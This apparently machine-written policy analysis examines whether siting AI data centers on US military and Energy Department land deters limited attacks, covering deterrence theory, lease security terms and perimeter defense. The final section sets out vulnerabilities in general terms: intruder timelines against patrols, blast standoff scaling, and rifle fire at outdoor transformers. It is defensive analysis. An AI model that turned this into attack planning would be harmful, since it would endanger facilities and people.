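# Defending AI Data Centers on Federal Land: Base Perimeters, Air Defense, Cyber Protection and Deterrence by Denial

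## AI data centers on federal land and the attacks they might face

An AI data center is a site for training or running AI models, and it often draws hundreds of megawatts or more. Since 2025 the US government has offered companies land on military bases and Energy Department sites to build such centers. Officials mostly cite land, power and speed as reasons. Some also say that servers are safer on a base, which leads to a larger argument about deterrence. If fences, counter-drone systems, air defenses and military cyber units make a limited attack likely to fail, the argument goes, a rival has little reason to try one. How far this holds depends a good deal on what is built on the land, who owns it, how much of it exists yet and what kind of attack is attempted.

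### What an AI data center consists of

The chips are the expensive part of an AI data center. AI models train and run on these specialized processors, which sit in servers mounted in rows of racks in large halls. High-speed networks connect the chips so that many thousands of them can work on one model at once. People in the field call the chips, servers and power together "compute". Everything else on the site keeps the chips powered, cooled and connected.

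Electricity reaches the site over transmission lines or from a power plant next door, and substations step the voltage down for the data halls. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to a utility rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). A center planned for Fort Bliss, the Army base at El Paso, would need 3 gigawatts by 2029. The local utility's entire system has about 2.9 gigawatts of generation, according to The Texas Tribune.

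Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Some centers remove it with cooling towers that evaporate water, while others recirculate water in a closed loop and cool it with air. OpenAI (2026) promises a closed loop for the campus it will rent near Piketon, Ohio. An air-cooled loop needs a lot of equipment outdoors, on roofs or in yards, to release the heat. Fiber-optic cables carry data in and out of the centers.

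An attacker does not need to reach the chips, because they stop working soon after they lose power or cooling. Operators plan for ordinary failures with spare equipment and backup supplies. In its latest offer of land, the Army wants leased sites to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it for at least 14 days (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). An hour's gap would interrupt a training run, but operators save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the last one. A burnt-out hall or a wrecked substation would be harder to recover from.

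The Ohio campus shows roughly how much could be lost in an attack. Draft terms from Pike County (2026) allow up to seventeen data center buildings on several thousand acres. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times report that the build-out could cost as much as $500 billion. That is up to $50 billion per gigawatt for a 10-gigawatt campus. Figures for a Kentucky site in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) work out to about $55 billion per gigawatt, though the two totals may not cover the same things.

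These facilities cannot move, and their locations are public. Newspapers have printed the road junction nearest to the Fort Bliss plot. It is harder to estimate how long a damaged center would take to replace, because companies publish timetables for construction but not for repair. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in Ohio in 2028, two years after signing, and the rest by 2032. Repair should be faster than that where the power lines and other buildings survive, but the owner would still have to buy new chips, which are in high demand, and large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. A fair guess is that repairing serious damage to one building would take months and replacing a whole campus would take years.

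### The federal siting program

The Energy Department moved first. In April 2025 it listed 16 of its sites as suitable for fast data center construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which aims to speed up federal permits for data centers and encourages building them on federal land. The next day the department picked four of its sites to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

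The biggest project is at the department's Portsmouth site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon that is not one of the four. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced the 10-gigawatt campus in March 2026, and in August OpenAI agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of it for 20 years. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, found that SB Energy's permit applications place multiple data centers on a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant, and it is unclear whether the first buildings will stand on federal land. OpenAI describes the project as spread across private land and cleaned-up federal land. A data center on the private part would be next to a federal site, not inside it. The county's terms, dated November 18, 2026, were still a draft for public comment.

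Paducah, also a former enrichment plant, is the other front-runner. On July 29, 2026, the department announced that the investment firm Brookfield would develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, with completion expected in 2031. The energy company NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the campus. State regulators still had to approve the power agreement. Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, is at an earlier stage. In July, the department's nuclear weapons agency chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt center there.

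Elsewhere the department has slowed down. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, 2026) reports that the department is, for now, turning away the proposals it received for Oak Ridge so that it can concentrate on completing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Even those two leading projects therefore lacked finished federal leases in late August 2026, when the article was written. For Idaho, Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, gave December 19, 2025 as the expected date for choosing a developer, but the department does not appear to have chosen one.

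The military branches started later. On October 15, 2025, the Air Force invited companies to lease land at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* puts the total at roughly 3,100 acres, more than 2,100 of them at Edwards. WMAL reports that the Edwards land is split among seven sites on the 300,000-acre base. Leases can run for up to 50 years, and each project must be worth more than $500 million and draw at least 100 megawatts.

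The Air Force hoped to choose its tenants in January 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. But the companies in the running for parcels at Arnold told the Air Force they would not bid, Miller reports in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. The Air Force has meanwhile added three bases in Alaska. *以土地换算力*, a Chinese business report by 李 that draws partly on the Financial Times, describes most of the military's newer projects as still in bidding and evaluation, without contracts.

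The Army has gone further with fewer sites. On March 26, 2026, it conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The selection gives each company the right to negotiate exclusively, and neither appears to have signed a lease so far. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) projects first operations in fiscal year 2027 at Fort Bliss and fiscal year 2029 at Dugway. The Army wants about 100 megawatts running at Fort Bliss by late 2027. 李 gives the investment as about $2 billion per project, which would buy some 40 megawatts at the Ohio and Kentucky rates, so the $2 billion must leave out the chips, most of the later phases, or both.

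In November 2026 the Army opened a second round with nine installations in nine states:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and proposals are due by January 18, 2027. The Army prefers a power plant and a data center together. It will consider a power plant alone but refuses bids for a data center alone, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that, in earlier contracting documents, the Fort Hood parcel lay within half a mile of homes and businesses, and possible sites at Fort Bragg were about as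 close to civilian housing.

Most of the program has not been built yet. Nobody can cite a working AI campus on a base as evidence of how well such sites are protected, but the government can still negotiate fences and guards at many of the sites.

### Who owns, pays for and uses the centers

The government keeps the land, and a private company pays for the data center built on it. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says that private companies will own the centers and be responsible for financing, building, operating and maintaining them. The Air Force gets rent in cash or in kind. Where a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force also gets first refusal on the electricity during a grid outage. The law behind the military leases, section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, requires payment of at least the lease's fair market value.

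The Air Force states that the centers "will primarily support commercial use", and it neither requires nor guarantees that it will be a customer. The Army does expect access to computing power in exchange for its land. At Fort Bliss, the plan is for Carlyle to use most of the capacity for its own business and for the military to have a more secure portion.

Ownership at Portsmouth is more complicated. The Energy Department controls part of the land, and SB Energy will build, own and operate the center. Nvidia will supply the computing hardware, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and back the first 4.25 gigawatts with its credit. OpenAI will be the tenant and will start paying as capacity becomes available. New gas plants with a planned capacity of 9.2 gigawatts would power the campus, and US officials say Japan is funding them under a 2025 trade deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive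 data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). OpenAI says it needs the capacity partly for "frontier training", or training the most capable models. A rival worried about American AI would care far more about that training than about soldiers' payroll records.

Major General Curtis Taylor, the commander at Fort Bliss, gave the clearest official version of the security case in April 2026. Using payroll as an example, he told reporters that "we have to protect those servers" and that this made military installations a useful place to build. His argument is reasonable for military data. It applies much less clearly to the larger, commercial part of the same complex, where the Army would be protecting someone else's business.

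### What counts as a limited attack

A state at war with the United States might strike a data center to hurt the American economy and armed forces. A state might also attack one in peacetime because it fears that an American lead in AI would become permanent. This fear is behind a theory known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

A limited attack is meant to damage or delay one or a few sites without starting a general war. The definition depends on the attacker's aim and the scale of the attack, not on the weapon used. It excludes theft alone, such as a spy copying a model, which is serious but leaves the data center working as well as before.

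The least violent attack is a cyberattack. An intruder might get into the cooling or power controls and shut down a data hall, or corrupt the software that distributes work among the chips. If the equipment survives, the operator might recover in hours or days. The attacker doesn't have to enter the country and can deny responsibility.

Covert sabotage is physical damage that a government arranges while hiding its role. Saboteurs might set a fire, cut fiber-optic cables, shoot at a transformer or slip a faulty part into a shipment. An insider, someone who misuses authorized access, could do some of these things without breaking in.

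An attack with a few drones would be more violent and harder to pass off as an accident. Agents could launch small drones from a truck a mile or two away, or a state could send larger ones over a long distance, and these require very different defenses. Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March 2026.

The most severe attack in this range is a strike with a handful of cruise or ballistic missiles aimed at the data halls or substations. Paducah and Piketon are hundreds of miles from the sea, so only a state with long-range weapons could attempt one there. That state could hardly hide its responsibility, and it would be betting that the United States would respond with restraint.

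In a full-scale war, an enemy prepared to fire hundreds of missiles, or nuclear ones, could exhaust the interceptors around a campus, or ignore the campus and destroy the power grid and gas pipelines that supply it. Fear of retaliation might prevent such a war, but the defenses at any one site would matter little. Being on a military base could even put a data center at greater risk, because the enemy would probably want to hit the base anyway.

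The boundary of a limited attack is not always clear. Although Iran was at war with the United States in March 2026, its drones hit only a few buildings, in countries hosting an American company, which roughly fits the definition. An attacker can hope that its strike will stay limited, but that also depends on how the country it hits responds.

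## Deterrence by denial and the argument for applying it to compute

A government can discourage an attack by threatening to retaliate or by making the attack likely to fail. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder named these deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial at the end of the 1950s, and developed them into a theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). For Snyder, denial meant military forces that could stop an enemy from taking territory, while punishment mostly meant nuclear weapons. An attacker would strike a data center in Kentucky to damage or delay American AI, not to take territory, so denial there means preventing the damage.

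### Denial, punishment and resilience

Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defense. *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, by Yamashita, quotes him as saying that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, whereas defense reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. The same missile battery can deter a rival from attacking and defend against the rival if it attacks anyway. People who write about denial often confuse the two. *Legacies Worth Considering*, an article from the US Army War College, traces the confusion to two separate traditions, one about coercing an opponent and one about controlling what the opponent can do. The same confusion appears in discussions of base siting. When the commander at Fort Bliss said that the Army has to protect its servers, he was talking about defense. That protection would deter a rival only if it also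 persuaded the rival not to attack.

Later definitions put more weight on the attacker's state of mind. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, describes denial as making an action "infeasible or unlikely to succeed" and so taking away the aggressor's confidence. *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) presents this alongside Paul Davis's definition, which requires the adversary to see a credible capability and conclude that its remaining gains are too small to justify acting. Wilner and Wenger, in their edited collection *Deterrence by Denial*, write that punishment adds to the costs of an attack, while denial takes away its benefits.

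Mazarr considers denial more reliable than punishment. One reason to agree with him is that an attacker can doubt that a president would retaliate, especially against a nuclear power, but can hardly doubt that an air defense crew will fire at an incoming missile. In Yamashita's summary, Snyder also considers a response likely under denial and usually less likely under punishment, although punishment would hurt the attacker far more if it came. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, add that a state can demonstrate its defenses in exercises, which is easier than proving a will to retaliate, and that the defenses remain useful if deterrence fails.

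Bryan Clark and Dan Patt want the Pentagon to retire the concept of deterrence by denial, for six reasons that Rushby lists. Two are relevant here. They find the concept vague, and they doubt that it works against "grey-zone" operations, which are hostile acts below the threshold of open war, such as covert sabotage of a data center.

The vagueness often comes from resilience, the ability to keep working or recover quickly after a successful attack. Wilner and Wenger count it as denial. So do Zilincik and Sweijs, who divide denial into four "logics": destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, stopping an attack on its way, limiting the damage at the target, and making the damage matter less afterward. On this broad view, a backup campus is as much a form of denial as a missile battery. But a company can build resilience anywhere, without the Army's help, for example by spreading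 its chips over four private sites. The narrower usage is therefore better for judging base siting. It limits denial to stopping an attack or reducing what it destroys, and uses resilience for what happens afterward.

Putting compute beside military assets could also deter attacks by raising the risk of retaliation. A strike on a data hall at Fort Bliss might kill soldiers, and a rival might fear that Washington would treat it as an attack on the armed forces. The soldiers would then act as a tripwire, a small force that a state places in harm's way so that an attack on it will set off retaliation. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) says that denial requires enough force near the target to hurt the attacker in the defense itself, while a tripwire only has to activate the response. Even unarmed office staff could therefore serve as a tripwire. Base siting may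 well have some of this effect, but it would be deterrence by punishment, and its strength would depend on Americans' willingness to escalate, which better radar would not increase.

### When an attack is worth making

A simple formula helps to keep these effects apart. Suppose a rival compares one attack with doing nothing. It attacks when

p × V − c − r > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what the damage is worth to the rival, c is the cost of mounting the attack, and r is the harm from retaliation multiplied by its likelihood. The rival gains V only if the attack succeeds, but in this version it bears c and r either way. All four are the rival's own estimates. Denial lowers p, resilience lowers V and punishment raises r.

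Suppose a drone attack has V = 100, c = 5 and r = 30. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and only their proportions matter. If p is 0.8, the attack is worth 80 − 5 − 30 = 45, and the rival attacks. If defenses cut p to 0.2, it is worth 20 − 5 − 30 = −15, and the rival does better by not attacking.

The attack breaks even when p is (c + r) ÷ V, or 0.35. Defenses therefore don't have to be close to perfect to deter the rival, a point Swan also draws from Wilner and Wenger's book in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*. But a moderate improvement may not deter anyone. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.5 will save some buildings, but the attack is still worth 15 to the rival.

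Changing the other quantities shows how much the result depends on them:

| Case | p | V | c | r | Worth to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defenses | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 30 | 45 |
| Strong defenses | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 30 | −15 |
| Strong defenses, no fear of retaliation | 0.2 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Strong defenses, target twice as valuable | 0.2 | 200 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Weak defenses, 60 percent of the loss made good elsewhere | 0.8 | 40 | 5 | 30 | −3 |

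If the attacker has no fear of retaliation, the strong defenses no longer deter it. The break-even chance of success drops to 5 percent, and few defenses can keep an attacker's chances below that. So even in an example that seems to show pure denial, deterrence depends heavily on the threat of punishment. A rival that expects to hide its role, as it might in a cyberattack or covert sabotage, has little fear of retaliation.

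Doubling V halves the break-even point, to 17.5 percent. So the more computing a company concentrates in one place, as at the Ohio campus, the better the defenses have to be to keep an attack unattractive.

V also depends on what the rival expects to happen if it does nothing. A government that believes the United States is about to gain a permanent lead in AI would count the avoided loss as part of the value of the attack. According to prospect theory, as Zilincik and Sweijs explain, people generally take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They warn that emotions can override this tendency, so the theory is a reason for caution about the formula but doesn't supply a better number. Still, the fear behind MAIM is a fear of losing, and a leader who has it might attack even when the odds are too poor to justify an attack under the formula.

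The formula also treats r as fixed, which is probably wrong. A president might well retaliate less for drones that crashed in the desert than for a burnt-out data hall. Suppose the United States retaliated only for successful attacks, and did harm worth 37.5 to the rival each time. The expected retaliation would still be 30 when p is 0.8. When p is 0.2, it would be only 7.5, and the attack would be worth 7.5 to the rival instead of −15. Better defenses would then weaken deterrence by punishment while strengthening deterrence by denial. Washington could avoid this by credibly threatening to retaliate for failed attacks too.

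In an older formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, deterrence is likely to hold when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the chance that the defender retaliates, C is the attacker's cost, R is the damage the attacker risks and B is the attacker's benefit. The formula assumes that the attacker gets the benefit only if the defender doesn't retaliate. That may suit an invasion, where a determined response can take back the gains, but it suits an attack on a data center less well. A drone can wreck a substation and also provoke retaliation, which won't repair the substation, so success and retaliation need separate terms.

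Denial and punishment overlap even with separate terms. Snyder wrote that nobody can make "an absolutely sharp distinction" between them, and *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* finds the same ambiguity in later scholarship. Much of the overlap is in c. An air force that loses ten bombers in a failed raid has been stopped and has also suffered a heavy loss. Losses hardly matter to an attacker using cheap drones, since it planned to lose them anyway. It might even get past the defenses by buying more drones. If sending more would bring p back to 0.8, the rival in the example could spend ten times its original budget before the attack stopped being worthwhile. Whether it would depends on how many drones the defenders can shoot down.

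### Four hard cases

If OpenAI kept an idle copy of its Ohio capacity in another state, a rival would gain much less by hitting Ohio. The Ohio site would be as easy to hit as before, so this is not denial in the narrow sense. Swan quotes the cyber strategist Martin Libicki, who calls this kind of effect "indirect denial through resilience". In the table's last row, making up 60 percent of the loss is enough to deter an attack, even without a fence. But no company is going to leave gigawatts of expensive chips idle when customers are waiting for them. A likelier arrangement is several smaller campuses, all in use, so that losing any one of them slows the company down without stopping it. That would sacrifice some of the economic advantages of a giant campus, and it would work equally well on private land.

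A guard who can identify an attacker but can't stop one doesn't change p. He raises r, because the attacker now expects the US government to know whom to blame. In the example, r would have to rise from 30 to more than 75 to deter a rival facing weak defenses. The guard's evidence could still be valuable. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations but finds it harder to establish proof that the public will believe. The same could easily be true of drones launched from a parked truck, and film of the crew would help. But identifying attackers is deterrence by punishment, even though the guard looks like part of the site's defenses. If he can also lock a gate and delay intruders until armed police arrive, p falls, and he contributes to denial.

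Secret defenses have the opposite weakness. A jammer that nobody outside the base knows about lowers an attack's real chance of success, but the rival's estimate stays at 0.8, so the rival attacks. The drones crash and the data center survives, but deterrence has failed. The American Interest accordingly insists that an adversary has to know about the defender's capabilities. But commanders have good reasons to hide the details, because a rival that learns which frequencies the jammer covers can build drones that use others. The sensible compromise is to publicize the defense's existence, perhaps with a filmed test, and keep the specifications secret. A secret defense can also start to deter after a failed attack reveals it. A dummy radar that a rival mistakes for a real one would deter without defending anything, at least until somebody tested it.

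Denial is weakest against an attacker that wants publicity more than damage. A drone that crashed in flames inside an Army base would make the news whether or not it hit a server, so this attacker gains something even from a failed attack. If the attention is worth 40 to the attacker, the value of attacking the well-defended site rises from −15 to 25. A famous base may attract even more coverage.

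START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, describes a strategy for deterring terrorists by denial. It combines physical hardening, such as locks on cockpit doors, with a refusal to make concessions, which is meant to take away the political reward. Zilincik and Sweijs reply that concessions and negotiations are only two of the many benefits terrorists can get from an attack, and it is hard to see how any government could deny them newspaper coverage.

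States also want attention, but usually to achieve some further goal. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, interpret Iran's 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf partly as a threat that more would follow unless Iran got what it wanted. Iran later declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets. Such a threat is more convincing if the drones reach their targets, so denial should have some effect on a state that attacks to make a threat, and less on a group that would be satisfied with publicity.

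### Proposals to defend data centers as national assets

The idea that the government should defend commercial data centers predates most of the leases. In December 2024, Zelikow, Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Jason Matheny (the head of RAND) warned in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that data centers are easy to identify and target, and that the incentive to target them will grow if they become an important source of national power. They expected companies to need the government's help in understanding the threats, and to look to governments "to actively defend them". The passage is as much a forecast of what companies will want as a recommendation, and it doesn't specify what active defense would include or who would pay for it.

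The most specific proposal is in *Data Centers at Risk*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in late 2025. It calls on the federal government to designate "National Compute Nodes", clusters of data centers that both the economy and the military depend on. The nodes would get physical defenses "comparable to strategic ports and air bases", backup systems, and priority for transformers, fiber routes and electricity. The paper also recommends spreading data centers over more regions, creating a national reserve of critical grid components, and running wargames in which military commanders have to cope with losing some of their computing.

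Much of that list concerns resilience. The article opens with an Amazon outage in October 2025 that looked like a software fault, which air defenses would not have prevented. The institute puts the wait for new transformers at over two years, so an attacker that destroyed a few could keep a campus without power long after the attack. A national reserve would shorten the outage wherever the campus was. The proposal also calls for hard physical defenses, but it uses air bases as a standard of protection and doesn't ask for the nodes to be built on them.

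Vogt and Kollars are more cautious, asking for planning without proposing particular weapons or sites. They call data centers "key terrain", the military term for ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it, and want commanders to think about defending them in a conflict. They expect distance and borders to protect most sites in the United States from all but the most aggressive attacks. But if a large share of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, they argue, planners would have to consider how to protect those campuses from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes.

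Gekker and colleagues focus on deterrence by punishment. They asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked as the most important. Their version of that strategy relies largely on responses such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It would fill a gap, because the United States has made no clear commitment to protect privately owned AI systems or to respond to attacks on them. A rival considering a commercial data center as a target currently has to guess r and may underestimate it.

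They also warn that naming strategic sites could advertise their value and vulnerability. With an official list of National Compute Nodes, a rival's planners would know where to start. This is a modest worry for the biggest campuses, since their locations are already public, but it would matter more for a smaller center whose importance to the military wasn't publicly known.

### The argument in four premises

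These proposals mostly take it for granted that defending data centers is worthwhile. The deterrence argument for putting them on federal land has to establish more:

1. Federal siting brings a data center real protection that it would not otherwise have.
2. The protection sharply lowers a rival's chance of success.
3. The rival believes this.
4. No other route to the same end is nearly as good for the rival.

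If all four premises hold, a rational rival won't attack the data center or switch to another way of attacking American compute. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41 percent.

The policy could still be worth having if the deterrence argument fails, although it would no longer support the claim that a limited attack won't happen. If the protection is real but a rival doesn't believe in it and attacks, the attack will most likely fail and the country will keep its data center. If the rival does believe in the protection and finds another route, the defenses have at least pushed it onto its second choice, which might do less damage or take longer to prepare.

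The fair way to judge how much real protection a base adds is to compare it with a well-run private site, because a company spending tens of billions of dollars on a campus will put up fences and hire guards wherever it builds. Land on a base doesn't automatically come with a missile battery, or with soldiers whose orders cover a tenant's buildings. The added protection is likely to differ from lease to lease, and between the federal and private parts of the Ohio campus.

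How much the protection lowers p depends on the kind of attack. A guarded perimeter may stop a saboteur on foot but not a cruise missile, and a jammer that brings down small drones does not protect against a corrupted software update. Each kind of attack has its own p and its own break-even point, so giving a site a single chance of surviving "an attack" is misleading.

The rival's belief is the hardest of the four to check from outside. The rival's intelligence services can photograph radars and launchers from space and read American audits that describe the gaps. It may have tested a new drone that it expects the defenses to miss. If years go by without an attack, Americans could not tell from that alone whether the rival was impressed by the defenses, feared retaliation, or never wanted to attack.

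The formula compares one attack with doing nothing, but a capable state has several methods to choose from, and making drones unattractive leaves a cyberattack or a bribed technician just as attractive. Swan compares denial to securing a parked car, where cameras and anti-theft devices make thieves more likely to choose an easier target. That result is good enough for the car's owner, but not for the government if the easier target is another American data center or a substation near the data center it has just defended.

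## What a base perimeter gives a leased data center

The first premise looks strongest for ground attacks, since military bases already have fences, gates and armed patrols. But a data center on leased base land may be outside the base's fence, with its own gate and guards.

### Moving the fence

The Air Force expected to be asked whether construction workers and data center staff at leased sites would have to pass through base security every day and undergo background checks. It promises to "make every effort" to work with the tenant on a new perimeter ("move the fence") so that people can reach the site without going through installation security. Workers will have to meet the base's own requirements only if the parcel's location makes a new perimeter infeasible. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, posted by Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee,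 contains the same promise, so the policy is not limited to one base.

The Air Force therefore prefers the data center to sit on government-owned land where the base's gate guards don't control entry. The base fence would run between the data center and the rest of the base. It would protect the runways from anyone who got into the data center, but an attacker coming from a public road could reach the servers without crossing it.

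At Edwards, the California base with most of the land the Air Force is offering, the parcels lie "around the inside perimeter". Land just inside an outer fence is the easiest to fence off from the rest of the base, and an attacker can approach it from outside without crossing miles of base. A railroad splits one of the sites into pieces of about 347 and 166 acres. The Air Force also advertises the parcels as "military-patrolled federal property", but it doesn't say how often patrols would drive past a site that has its own gate, or whether they would go in.

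The base also has reasons to keep the tenant outside its fence. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) that letting many people onto a base creates openings for espionage and sabotage. An Air Force spokesperson promised precautions to protect "the installation and its assets", which need not include a tenant's servers. Moving the fence so that the data center sits outside it largely addresses Pettyjohn's concern, because construction crews stay off the base. The tenant's staff also avoid a daily line at the gate. Both the base and the tenant therefore have good reasons to choose this arrangement, even though it gives the data center less military protection.

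If the base leaves its fence where it is, data center workers would go through the base's usual screening. For people without military identification, that generally means proving their identity and passing a check of criminal and terrorism records. The check would catch a wanted felon, but it is much less thorough than a security clearance investigation.

### Who guards, vets, pays and responds

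The Army leaves most of the security work to the tenant. Its notice for the first round, which covered Fort Bliss, Dugway, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, requires each project to be viable without any Army contribution, "monetary or otherwise". A permanent detail of military police would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Bidders also had to submit a plan for dealing with cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. The tenant therefore designs its own security, though it could presumably ask the Army for help.

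The notice doesn't specify who would staff the gate, vet the workers or respond to an alarm. The sample lease attached to it may, and the U.S. Army told bidders that the lease's substantive terms were not negotiable. When the Army announced that it had chosen Carlyle for Fort Bliss and CyrusOne for Dugway, it made the companies responsible for everything from financing to decommissioning but did not mention guards, fences or vetting.

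The terms are clearer for the nine installations the Army offered in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Army Opens Nine Sites to Power and Data Center Proposals* (2026) lists security among the tenant's duties over the life of the project, again with no Army contribution.

The Army wants some of these sites to be unusually secure. Its first preference is for hardened, physically isolated campuses built for Top Secret work under the ICD 705 standard, according to *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026), a report from J News Network, a small Ohio outlet. Intelligence agencies use ICD 705 for rooms where people handle their most sensitive information. It covers features such as walls, locks, alarms and protection against eavesdropping. A building that meets the standard is harder to break into, but ICD 705 is designed to protect secrets and doesn't make a cooling yard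 resistant to gunfire. Large AI facilities are the Army's second preference, and the report gives an energy-efficiency target for them but no comparable security standard.

The Air Force is offering twelve parcels on three bases in Alaska, and the developer will be responsible for "all aspects of the project", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. Machine-written summaries of the answers to bidders, posted with the U.S. Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026), suggest that tenants could have dedicated access points and would pay for emergency services by the call. The Air Force expects the cost to be trivial. It is unclear whether "emergency services" includes armed security forces or only firefighters and ambulances.

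The Energy Department does not appear to have published lease terms for guarding Portsmouth or Paducah. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, explain that the department leases land under the Atomic Energy Act and the law that created the department. Those laws authorize the leases but don't commit the department's guards to protecting the tenant.

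| | Air Force | Army, first four bases | Army, nine bases | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who guards the site | Not stated | Bidder proposes a security plan | Tenant | Not stated |
| Who vets workers | The base, but only if it can't move the fence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who pays | Tenant pays to build and run the site; guards not mentioned | Tenant, with no Army contribution | Tenant, with no Army contribution | Not stated |
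| Who responds to an intrusion | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row is the most worrying. If a tenant's guard at Fort Bliss reported armed men at the fence, the duty to respond might fall to military police, the county sheriff or nobody in particular. That depends partly on the land's legal status. On some federal land only federal officers have ordinary police powers, while on other land the state keeps its authority and local police respond as they would anywhere. A paragraph in the lease or in a separate agreement with the base could settle who must respond.

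Leasing out federal land gives the government some extra power over the tenant. Doran and colleagues note that federal leases give the agency inspection rights, which are usually more limited when a private landowner leases out a site. An Army inspector could find a broken camera or an unlocked gate, but could require repairs only if the lease set a standard for them. If an agency also buys computing from the center, its purchasing contract typically adds rules on physical and information security. Those rules may help at the military's portion of Fort Bliss, but they won't help much at the Air Force sites, where the Air Force isn't promising to buy anything.

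### What fences, land and patrols can stop

Guards stop an intruder if they notice him and get to him before he reaches his target. Suppose cutting a fence takes one minute, crossing 400 meters of open ground takes two, and forcing a door takes three. Guards who see him start cutting have six minutes to stop him. A team posted on the site can probably get there in time. A patrol ten miles away, driving at 60 miles an hour, needs ten minutes and arrives after he is inside.

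Empty land is therefore useful against an intruder mainly when somebody is watching it and armed help is close by. A base doesn't guarantee that help will be close. Edwards, for example, covers about 470 square miles. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, in In These Times, quotes a local opponent of the Fort Bliss project who complains that the Army is putting the data center "far away from their soldiers". His complaint is about who bears the pollution, but the same distance would slow a military response.

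Distance works much better against a car bomb. The peak pressure of a blast depends on the scaled distance

Z = R ÷ W^(1/3)

where R is the distance from the explosion and W is the weight of the explosive. The same Z gives about the same peak pressure, so an attacker who is kept twice as far away needs eight times as much explosive. A ton (1,000 kilograms) of explosive at 300 meters produces about the same peak pressure as one kilogram at 30 meters, although the larger blast lasts longer and so does more damage. It would break windows and perhaps damage light outdoor equipment, but a concrete data hall would probably stay standing.

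Land provides standoff only if a barrier stops trucks from driving across it. The smallest Edwards site on the Air Force's list is about 136 acres. If it were square, it would be about 740 meters across, with room for about 300 meters of standoff around a small cluster of buildings in the middle. A developer who fills the parcel with data halls loses most of that distance. Base land beyond the parcel's edge helps only on the side that faces the base.

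Three hundred meters is little protection against a rifle. Transformers and cooling equipment are large, stand outdoors and don't move, and a competent shooter can hit them from several times that distance. In 2013, gunmen outside the fence of the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, damaged 17 transformers in about twenty minutes and left before the police found them. A solid wall around the transformers would have helped more than a wider field, because it would have hidden them and made them harder to hit. Some of the Army's possible parcels at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg are within about half a mile of homes and businesses, where a shooter could park without attracting attention.

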